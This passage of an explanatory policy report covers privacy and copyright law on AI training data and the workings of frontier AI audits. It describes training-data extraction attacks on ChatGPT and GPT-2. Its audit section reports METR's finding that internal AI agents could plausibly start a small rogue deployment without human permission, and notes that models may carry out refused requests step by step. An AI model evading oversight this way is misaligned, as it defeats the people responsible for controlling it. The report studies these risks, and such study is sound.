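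### The legitimate-interest test applied to a web scrape

Suppose a company wants to build a general chatbot and plans to scrape news sites, personal blogs, a photo-sharing platform that forbids scraping, and a forum where people discuss their illnesses. To rely on legitimate interest, it must pass three tests and document its reasoning.

The company must first have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real, a test few developers are likely to fail. The EDPB gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example of such an interest, so the company passes. A developer that has not yet decided how people will use its model should at least say whether its aim is commercial or scientific, and whether the model is for its own use or for others.

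The use of the data must also be necessary, meaning that it serves the interest and that no less intrusive method would work equally well. Teaching a model to write doesn't require phone numbers or bank details, so the company should filter them out. It should also consider synthetic data, and set precise criteria for what to collect instead of following every link. However, the EDPB accepts that training can require very large volumes of data, and in practice this test is more likely to shrink a dataset than to prevent its use.

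The third test, the balance, is where most of the difficulty lies. The company must weigh its interest against the effect on the people in the data, taking into account how private the data are, how many people are involved, what could happen to them, and whether they could reasonably expect this use. Its four sources come out differently:

- The blogs are the easiest case, because their authors chose to publish to everyone.
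- The news sites are harder, since the people in the stories usually did not publish the information themselves.
- Users of the photo platform cannot reasonably expect scraping when the platform forbids it and uses technical barriers to stop it, so the company should leave it out.
- The illness forum falls under a separate rule. The GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, political opinions, sexual orientation and similar matters unless a specific exception applies, however the balance comes out.

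If the balance still goes against the company, it can add safeguards. It could let people opt out before collection starts, or wait between collecting the data and training on them so that people have time to object. Safeguards that the GDPR already requires do not count.

The EDPB gives an example from each end of the scale. A company that gathers public voice recordings to build a voice generator, and takes no steps against misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. A company building a text model generally can, if it uses only freely accessible material that people have plainly made public themselves, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation, names its sources and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights. The second company is unusually careful, and an ordinary web crawl picks up a great deal that people have written about others. Many of the largest training sets therefore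 probably fall between the two examples, where the guidelines give no clear answer.

Some sensitive data will also get through any filter, for example when a blogger mentions a friend's depression. A strict reading of the GDPR would therefore make every large scrape unlawful. To avoid this result, the EDPB draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB thinks the same reasoning can cover an AI developer that collects such data by accident, provided that its activity is similar enough to a search engine's, that it could not reliably have detected the data beforehand, and that it works to keep the data out of the model's answers. The developer must also delete the data from the dataset as soon as it finds them.

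The comparison is strained because a search engine can remove a link within minutes, while a developer cannot remove a fact from a trained model in the same way. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB for admitting that developers may not know what they have collected and cannot easily remove it from a model, but objects that the requirements do not always account for these limits.

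### When a model is itself personal data

If a trained AI model contains personal data, the GDPR applies every time someone runs it. Otherwise, the GDPR stops applying to the model when training ends. In September 2024, Ireland's regulator, which supervises many of the large US technology companies in Europe, asked the EDPB whether trained models contain personal data. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it depends on the model.

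Models designed to reproduce personal data, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, always contain personal data. Under the EDPB's test, any other model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining such data by asking it questions, even accidentally, are both insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. A model that anyone can download must therefore withstand a wider range of extraction methods than a model that only a company's own staff can access.

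A developer that claims its model is anonymous bears the burden of proof. It should be able to show how it chose and filtered its data, whether it used training methods that limit what the model retains about individuals, and how well the model resisted known attacks, such as membership inference, which tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training data. The European Data Protection Board cautions that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks the test covered. A developer that cannot document its claim may be in breach of the GDPR for that reason alone.

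Ireland's regulator also asked what happens when a company has trained a model unlawfully, for example because it failed the balancing test. The EDPB considered three situations.

| After the unlawful training | Consequence for later use |
|---|---|
| The same company runs a model that still contains personal data | An order to delete the data would also prevent their later use. Without one, regulators judge each case, and the unlawful start counts against the company |
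| Another company runs a model that still contains personal data | That company should have checked how the developer obtained the data, and whether a regulator or court had found a breach |
| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone runs it | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, though regulators can still act on the original training |

Regulators can respond to the original breach with a fine, a temporary ban on processing, or an order to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that part cannot be erased separately, they can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, but only if this is proportionate given the seriousness of the breach, the risk to people, and what is technically and financially feasible. Italian law is stricter, since it bars the use of any unlawfully processed data.

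The third situation gives developers a good reason to prevent leaks. It also means a company could train a model unlawfully, anonymise it, pay a fine and keep it, unless a regulator ordered its deletion. The larger the investment in a model, the harder it would be for a regulator to defend such an order as proportionate.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

Meta planned to start training its AI models on 27 May 2025 with public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe, including old posts. Users who did not want this had to object. On 12 May the consumer advice centre of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an injunction. It argued that Meta could not simply rely on its legitimate interest, and that the matter was urgent because data are hard to retrieve once they have gone into an AI model, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. Hamburg's data protection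 commissioner also opened urgent proceedings, seeking to keep German users' data out of training for at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025). Either case could have led to a short pause for one company and one set of data.

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected the application on 23 May. After a preliminary review, it found no breach of the GDPR or of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms (Digital Policy Alert, *Germany*). The court said that Meta was "pursuing a legitimate end" and could use the data without users' consent (The Express Tribune, *Germany backs Meta's plans for AI data usage*, 2025).

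In weighing the interests, the judges considered that Meta had announced its plans in 2024, told users about their right to object and waited until the end of May to begin. They found for Meta even though they accepted that the posts might include sensitive data and data about minors. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* predicted that this point would draw criticism.

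Lawyers disagreed about the result. The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the court's reasoning convincing and in line with the EDPB's opinion. The legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch published a long critique, summarised in FAU's *Blogged* (2025), that raised serious concerns about how the Cologne case was conducted. Pesch also analysed an August 2025 judgment in which the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig rejected a Dutch foundation's urgent application against the same training. That court found no urgency because the training had begun months earlier, so it did not decide whether the training was lawful.

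The Cologne ruling gives AI developers only limited support. It was preliminary and does not bind other courts. Meta was also using posts from its own services, so it could notify its users and give them a form for objecting. A company that scrapes other people's websites can do neither, so it would have a harder time passing the balancing test. Even Meta's form did little for people without an account who appear in someone else's posts.

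The consumer organisation filed its application fifteen days before training started, and the court decided four days before the start. A later application faced the objection that it was no longer urgent, although the harm to people whose data is used becomes harder to undo once training has started.

### Why erasure is hard

A company can delete a person's record from a database, but a language model doesn't store personal data in separate records. During training, a program compares the model's prediction of the next piece of text with the actual text, then slightly adjusts the model's weights to improve the prediction. After trillions of these pieces, every document has influenced a huge number of weights, and no identifiable part of the model corresponds to any one person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) acknowledges that, with current technology, developers cannot easily delete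 personal data from a trained model.

Models also memorise some passages word for word, especially those that appear many times in the training data. The EDPB cites two experiments showing this. In one, from 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and checked the 1,800 passages that seemed most likely to be memorised against its training data. They found that the model had memorised 604 of them, some of which contained people's names, phone numbers and addresses.

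In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began producing other text instead, including passages from its training data. With about $200 worth of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, and about 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information. ChatGPT had seemed to leak very little under ordinary questioning, which supports the EDPB's warning about what a passed test proves. Both experiments used models that are now old, so their figures are not a basis for estimating how much a 2026 model would reveal. They do show that models memorise training data and that a developer can underestimate how much.

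The only certain way to remove someone's data from a model is to retrain the model without that data. Retraining a frontier model for every deletion request would be far too slow and expensive. Companies instead use output filters, which block certain information from the model's responses but leave it in the weights. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the filter.

Researchers have tried machine unlearning, which is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, at a fraction of the cost of retraining. The results so far are discouraging. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities and found that the models kept, on average, 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight with less precision, a routine way to make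 a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%, which showed that most of the information had still been in the models.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger reached a similar result that year with a different method. They made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and then tested them on the rest. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining. Both teams worked with models far smaller than today's frontier systems, and better unlearning methods may follow. The EDPB says developers should consider unlearning in the longer term, and relies on filters until then.

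The GDPR's right to erasure mostly protects people before a model is trained. Afterwards, a company can delete someone's posts from its dataset and keep them out of the next model, but the current model will usually stay as it is.

### The United States

The US has no general federal privacy law. Separate statutes protect particular kinds of information, such as medical records held by hospitals and insurers, credit reports, and data that online services collect from young children. None of them requires a developer to have a lawful basis for scraping the web. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that trains on its customers' data faces much greater legal risk if it promised not to.

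About twenty US states have general privacy laws, but even the best known, California's Consumer Privacy Act, excludes most of what developers scrape. It does not treat information as personal if the person has lawfully made it available to the public, and its right to deletion covers only data that a business collected from the consumer. Developers are therefore largely free to take a public blog post about the author's divorce in California, whereas under the GDPR the post is still personal data and they need a legal basis for using it. California law is clearer than EU law on whether AI systems can contain personal information. Since 2025, it has stated that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it, while the EDPB leaves this to a case-by-case assessment.

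The GDPR applies to American developers that offer services to people in the EU. But the United States has much less law of its own on data collection than the EU does, so existing US law offers less at that stage as an alternative to a pause.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon relax its data protection rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The amendments to the AI Act, which postponed some of its deadlines, have been in force since July 2026, but the changes to data protection law are still under negotiation. The most disputed change, Article 88c in the Commission's draft, would add to the GDPR a statement that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI.

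In April 2026 member states rejected the article, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported, and moved its substance to a recital, an explanatory passage with no binding force of its own. On 21 October the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced a common position that restores the article as Article 88 bis. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, but Germany's reported objections concerned cookie rules and trade secrets more than AI training.

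None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political camps were still far apart in early October.

The Council's text also has a narrow exception for sensitive data. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), such data may appear in a training set only incidentally. A company that finds them must delete them or, if this is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties. The Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. But it added a rule that pseudonymised data, which have been stripped of names and other direct identifiers, do not count as personal for a company that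 cannot work out whom they describe. A developer that buys pseudonymised training data could therefore fall outside the GDPR.

Supporters of the AI article want legal certainty. The Brussels think tank CERRE, in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), counts the article among the package's real gains, because doubts about the lawful basis have held back AI development in Europe. The industry group EAIF (2026) argues that these doubts have led European companies to train their models abroad, with no benefit to the people whose data is used. It denies that the article would create an exception for AI, since companies would still have to pass the balancing test and respect objections. The law firm Noerr adds in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* that consent is barely workable.

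Opponents expect the article to favour AI companies before any interests are weighed. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) accepts that legitimate interest can be a proper basis if companies apply all three steps correctly, but fears that a special provision for AI would create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is legal. It also objects to favouring one technology in a law meant to treat all technologies alike. The privacy organisation noyb goes much further. Its publication *AI* describes the Council's text as a "digital expropriation" that would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, including data people entered decades ago. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, expects the largest US companies to gain most because they hold the most data.

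The two sides read the same article differently. Cornelißen points out that the Council's text refers to the existing ground of legitimate interest, which includes the balancing test. This seems the more natural reading, and it makes noyb's claim that such processing would be automatically lawful look overstated. noyb's criticism of the safeguards is stronger. The right to object and the general duty to take protective measures already apply to companies that rely on legitimate interest, so repeating them adds nothing.

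If the balancing test remains, industry would also gain less than it expects. The EDPB and the Cologne court already accept that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for AI training. Companies cannot predict how the balancing test will come out for a particular dataset, and the article would not resolve that uncertainty. Training abroad does not exempt a European company from the GDPR either, since the regulation applies to companies established in the EU wherever they process the data.

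The article would also leave the erasure problem unsolved. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* notes that the right to object becomes largely theoretical once a model has learned from the data. A compulsory waiting period between collection and training would protect people better than restating the right, because they could object while the company could still remove their data. The EDPB currently only suggests such a period as a safeguard.

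## Copyright law and training data

Copyright gives writers, musicians, photographers and publishers control over who copies their work, and training an AI model requires copying. A regulator usually enforces data protection law, but copyright owners can sue for damages themselves, and many have done so since 2023. So far, courts have been much harder on developers for how they obtained works than for training on them.

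Using a novel to train a chatbot can involve several acts that courts judge separately, so a developer can win on one and lose on another in the same case. The developer first acquires the novel by buying it, scraping it from a website or downloading it from a pirate library. It then makes more copies on its own computers to train the model. The trained model may hold passages of the novel in its weights, since models memorise some of their training data, and the chatbot may reproduce those passages for a user.

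### Fair use in three American cases

In the United States, most of these cases depend on fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Copying is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

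The oldest AI copyright case concerns Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Its editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a judgment. Thomson Reuters refused a licence to Ross Intelligence, a startup that wanted to build a rival search tool. Ross then bought training questions and answers that a contractor's lawyers had based on the headnotes. In February 2025, Judge Bibas reversed much of his 2023 ruling and rejected Ross's fair-use defence (Bibas, 2025, *Memorandum Opinion*). He found that Ross had infringed 2,243 of the 21,787 headnotes in dispute and left the rest for trial, according to the ABA Journal.

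In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were both fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not, even if Anthropic later bought the same titles.

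Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors whose books it had used to train its Llama models. Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries, but Chhabria treated the downloads as a step towards training and judged the two together. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books to others while downloading them.

| Factor | *Ross* (Bibas) | *Bartz*, training only (Alsup) | *Kadrey* (Chhabria) |
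|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Against Ross: a commercial rival with a similar purpose | For Anthropic: highly transformative | For Meta: highly transformative |
| Nature of the work | For Ross: headnotes show little creativity | For the authors: expressive books | For the authors: expressive books |
| Amount taken | For Ross: users never saw the headnotes | For Anthropic: whole books, but none reached the public | For Meta: whole books, but training needs them |
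| Market effect | Against Ross: it meant to replace Westlaw | For Anthropic | For Meta, because the authors brought too little evidence |

The two California judges agreed on the outcome but disagreed about what counts as harm to the market. Suppose a model trained on a thousand romance novels can write new ones in minutes. It copies no sentence from any of them, but readers buy fewer novels by people. Alsup thought copyright law does not protect authors from this kind of competition. He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also leads to more competing books.

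Chhabria called that comparison inapt, because a company with a language model can flood a market in a way that one person teaching children to write cannot. He thought this "market dilution" would often make unlicensed training unlawful. However, the plaintiffs had barely argued the point and had no meaningful evidence of lost sales. His decision therefore reads almost like instructions for future plaintiffs. It binds only Meta and the thirteen authors who sued.

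Chhabria's argument is the better reading of the fourth factor, which concerns how the copying affects the work's value and does not require the defendant to sell the same text. But dilution is hard to prove, because an author would have to separate sales lost to AI-written books from sales lost for other reasons, and show that the AI-written books would have competed less well if the AI had not been trained on copyrighted books.

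Lost licence fees are another possible harm. Both California judges refused to count them, because an author is owed a fee for training only if training without permission is unlawful, which is the question in dispute. Bibas did count harm to a potential market for AI training data.

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld Bibas's ruling. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called this the first American appellate decision on fair use and AI training. Ross's lawyer had told the judges in June that the ruling put "the core technology of the AI revolution" in question, according to the Third Circuit's transcript (2026). The court disagreed, and in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which a company had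 used a competitor's materials for a very similar purpose.

Opinions on the ruling are predictably divided. Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, wrote *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Supporters of Ross had argued in the *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025) that a single headnote is not original enough for copyright. They also relied on merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Authors Alliance, an organisation of authors who favour wide access to their work, says in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got merger wrong and did fair use a disservice.

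The decision probably matters less for chatbots than either camp suggests. The judges said they were not deciding a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but lawyers expect plaintiffs to test the reasoning in other AI lawsuits almost immediately. Ross's tool retrieved existing judgments and did not generate text. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* reported that Thomson Reuters had also argued that Ross could have trained on the judgments it already had, whereas the developer of a general chatbot has no comparable substitute for novels. The Third Circuit covers Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, so its decisions do not bind the California courts that heard *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The ruling poses the greatest risk to a developer that trains on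 one company's product to replace it.

### What Anthropic paid

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing trial only over the pirated library. US law lets a court award $750 to $30,000 per infringed work without proof of actual loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic settled in late summer 2025. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, rejecting objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large (TechSpot, *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*, 2026).

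Anthropic's settlement is worth $1.5 billion and covers a little over 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). This comes to about $3,100 a book before legal costs, and authors often have to share it with their publishers. Copyright owners have claimed about 91% of the books. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed the week of 23 November 2026 for the first payments, which would cover about 70% of each award. The rest would follow after Anthropic's last payment into the fund.

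| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible award at trial | 482,000 × $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | 482,000 × about $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Highest possible award at trial | 482,000 × $150,000 | $72 billion |

Anthropic paid about four times the legal minimum for each of the 482,000 books in the class, and 2% of the maximum. Those books were only a small part of the seven million files it downloaded, because the class excluded duplicates, books without a standard identifying number, and books whose owners had not registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. The payment comes to about $214 per downloaded file.

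Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so the company's $1.5 billion settlement was dozens of times the cost of that training run. But Anthropic raised $13 billion from investors in the month it announced the settlement, when its revenue was about $5 billion a year. By February 2026, it reported that revenue had reached an annual rate of $14 billion. At that rate, the settlement equals less than six weeks of revenue.

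The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not the models. It releases the company only from claims about its past conduct, so it does not license future training. Under Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic did not need a licence to train on books that it bought and scanned. The case therefore gives developers a reason to buy their books, but no reason to train less.

### Text and data mining in Europe

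The European Union has no general fair-use defence, but its 2019 copyright directive contains an exception for text and data mining. The directive defines this as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Anyone may copy a work for this purpose, including commercially, if they have lawful access to it and the owner has not reserved the right. Research organisations and cultural institutions have a separate exception that owners cannot opt out of.

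The EU adopted the directive more than three years before ChatGPT, and rights holders have argued that legislators never meant it to cover generative AI. The AI Act of 2024 weakens that argument considerably. It requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs, which would make little sense if the exception did not cover training.

For works on the open web, an owner has to opt out in a machine-readable way. The usual method is robots.txt, a text file on a website that lists which automated crawlers may fetch which pages. It is a crude tool for this job:

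- The person who runs the website writes the file, so a novelist cannot use it to protect copies of her book on other people's sites.
- A website has to name the crawlers it wants to block, or block all of them and risk disappearing from search engines. Google offers a separate setting, Google-Extended, for refusing AI uses without leaving its search results.
- The file has no effect on pages that a developer has already collected.

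Courts have not settled what else counts as machine-readable. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg held that a sentence in ordinary language in a photo agency's terms of use was not machine-readable in 2021, when the nonprofit LAION compiled a dataset of images, because software at the time could not reliably interpret it. The same sentence might qualify today, since language models can read terms of use.

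The copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply with these rules. Signatories promise to adopt a copyright policy, to obey robots.txt and other widely used opt-out signals, and not to get around paywalls. They must keep their crawlers away from websites that European courts or authorities have found to persistently infringe copyright on a commercial scale, take proportionate steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works, and give rights holders a contact for complaints. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The AI Act still requires both companies to have a copyright policy, but they can choose how to write it.

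The public summaries of training data do not list individual works, so rights holders can rarely tell whether a developer obeyed an opt-out. They mostly have to rely on the developer, or on the EU's AI Office to investigate.

### Copies inside a model

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, avoided the problem of missing records by asking ChatGPT for song lyrics. ChatGPT gave almost exact lyrics for nine well-known German songs in response to simple questions. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that the lyrics were too long and too close to the originals for the match to be a coincidence, and that OpenAI's models therefore contained copies of them.

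The court held that the text-and-data-mining exception did not cover those copies. The exception permits copying works to analyse them, but a model that has memorised a song contains the song itself. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached an apparently opposite result. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom, and its claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts in question. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna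 Smith held that a model which does not store any copyright works is not an infringing copy, however its developer made it. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over its watermark on some generated images. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

These rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, because Getty had accepted that Stable Diffusion's weights contained no copies of its photographs, while GEMA proved that it could extract the lyrics. Together, the rulings give developers a strong reason to filter outputs and to reduce memorisation, for example by removing duplicates from the training data, but no reason to stop training.

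Getty's abandoned claim about training shows that a developer can avoid a country's copyright law by training its model elsewhere, just as it could avoid a national pause. The AI Act addresses this by applying its copyright duties to any general-purpose model sold in the EU, wherever it was trained.

### Google's chatbot and the EU's highest court

The first generative AI case to reach the EU Court of Justice began when Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, summarized an article about relocating dolphins (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, objected to the summary and sued Google both for training on its articles and for using them in answers. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice.

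On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the two questions on training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles (*Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He still gave his view that the text-and-data-mining exception generally permits training on protected works. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun their deliberations and will give judgment later.

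That permission does not let developers take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or break through technical barriers, according to Cornelißen's (2026) summary of the opinion in *EuGH-Gutachten*. Szpunar and Alsup therefore reach much the same rule on pirated books under very different laws. Developers must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended as valid methods, and would accept terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

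Szpunar's advice on Gemini's answers is less favourable to Google. When someone asks about the news, Gemini can fetch web pages and write an answer from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. He thinks this can infringe publishers' rights if Google gets around a paywall or other barrier to fetch an article, or if the answer recognisably reuses the article's wording to the point that nobody needs to read the original. Anyone may report the facts in an article, because publishers own their wording and not the news. Google would be responsible if such copying was part of its business model or if it had failed to take credible and effective measures against it.

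Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may* (2026) described the opinion as a loss for the company. That is true of Gemini's news answers, which Google could change without retraining anything. On training, which matters more for AI development, the opinion is close to what developers had hoped for. Szpunar cautioned in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. If the judges follow his advice not to answer those questions, Europe will still have no binding ruling on training from its highest court.

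### Whether compliance slows development

OpenAI told a British House of Lords committee, in a submission published in January 2024, that training leading models without copyrighted material would be impossible. In March 2025 it told the US government that the AI race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use such material freely and American ones could not. If these claims were right, strict enforcement of copyright would work much like a pause.

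The evidence suggests that enforcing copyright law would mostly raise developers' costs. Anthropic moved from pirated books to printed ones and kept releasing stronger models. If buying and scanning a used book costs $20, an illustrative figure, Anthropic could have acquired all 482,000 books in the settlement for less than $10 million. Licences cost far more. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors a deal with a technology company at $5,000 a title for three years, split equally between author and publisher. At that price, licensing the same books for three years would cost about $2.4 billion, which the largest developers could pay.

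Researchers have also measured how much performance models lose when developers respect owners' wishes. In 2025 Dongyang Fan and colleagues in Switzerland trained small models with and without text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling. Excluding those sites hardly affected general knowledge, but it reduced performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where a few large publishers hold much of the best text. The same year, a group led by Nikhil Kandpal trained two models only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Both roughly matched models of the same size from Meta's first two generations of Llama.

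Those were small models, and Llama 2 was already two years old, so neither result proves that a developer could build a frontier model this way. Opt-outs are also spreading. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that robots.txt files now restricted more than a quarter of the text from the most important sources in one widely used web dataset, and that most of these restrictions had appeared within a year. A developer that obeyed every opt-out might therefore fall behind one that did not, especially in medicine and other sciences. This affects what companies can build, but it is far from making development impossible, and a company can reverse it by paying the publishers.

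Rights holders mainly want to be asked and paid, not to slow AI down. They point out that the companies that call their work indispensable also expect to earn enormous sums from it. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria similarly dismissed the idea that a ruling for authors would end the technology. He thought that if the books were as necessary as developers claimed, developers would find a way to pay for them.

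The harder problem is cost, because a university or a small company cannot pay $1.5 billion, negotiate with thousands of publishers or employ people to scan books. Ross closed in 2021, long before any court had decided its case, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. Google and Meta also have the advantage of large stores of their users' content. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars who take no money or instructions from interested parties, raised this concern in the Like Company case. In its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, it warned that a rash judgment could push Europe towards a licensing economy run by non-European multinationals, without ensuring that creators consented or received a fair share.

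Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, defends the European opt-out on similar grounds. He argues that requiring a licence for every work would be a major barrier for AI developers, while having no restrictions would leave creators without control. He acknowledges a trade-off, since easier access to data means less money for those who own it. He also thinks copyright can protect creators when a model produces something, and need not always protect them when a developer trains it. Meta funded the research and its conclusion favours Meta, but the scholars' independent warning supports a similar conclusion.

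Licensing does not have to favour large companies, though. A flat fee per book is hardest on a startup, while a share of revenue costs little until a product succeeds. In 2024, GEMA proposed a revenue-based licence that asked for 30% of the net income from AI services that generate music, though whether that rate is reasonable is a separate question.

Even very expensive licences would do little about the dangers that led people to ask for a pause, because copyright restricts material according to who owns it, regardless of how dangerous it is. A freely licensed paper on how a virus spreads is available to every developer, and a company that has paid for all its books may lawfully train a model of any capability. Szpunar writes that intellectual property law can address "only a small fraction" of AI's consequences. High data costs could reduce the number of companies able to build frontier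 models, which might make a slowdown easier to agree on. But this would also concentrate power, one of the harms that Gebru and colleagues accused the pause letter of ignoring.

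## How an audit of an AI developer works

Copyright and privacy law mostly govern how a developer obtains and uses data. An audit can also examine what the finished model does and how the company controls it, even if the company never releases the model. The outside auditor sets the scope and criteria, obtains access, gathers and tests evidence, and reports a conclusion. The auditor then repeats the work as the company and its models change.

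Accountants have long worked this way, but audits of leading AI developers are new. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed plan for them in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They wrote that the audits they wanted did not yet exist, though they counted a 2025 review by METR among the first at the lowest level of their plan. Several of them work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR, so they have an interest in the practice spreading.

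They define an audit as a combination of verification, which checks whether a company's claim is true, and evaluation, which measures how a system or practice performs. Running a set of test questions on a model is therefore an evaluation but not an audit.

### Scope and criteria

An audit can cover one model, one process (such as how a company decides to release a model) or the whole company. A narrow audit is quicker and cheaper, but people may take a correct finding about one part as a finding about everything. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it:

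- The auditor examines the public chatbot, while staff use an internal version with fewer restrictions.
- The company changes the filters, tools or instructions around a model after the auditor has tested it.
- Each part is safe alone but the combination is not. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out in small steps when it works as an agent with access to tools.
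- The public product is well protected, but the model's weights are not, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards.

They therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, covering misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

METR tried a company-wide assessment in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and unpublished information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. An audit tied to a product launch would probably have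 missed this risk, because it comes from models in use inside the company. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic company-wide assessment much more promising for this kind of risk than the usual assessment of one model at release.

An audit's criteria are harder to settle than its scope. An accountant checks a company's books against detailed accounting rules, but Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI that were specific enough to use. An auditor can check a company against its own safety framework, the law and good practice elsewhere. But laws such as SB 53 let each company write its own framework, and a company can easily satisfy a weak one.

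A good auditor also questions the criterion the developer uses. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of automating research, because the model could not fully replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected that this was the wrong test, because AI progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

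### What each kind of access reveals

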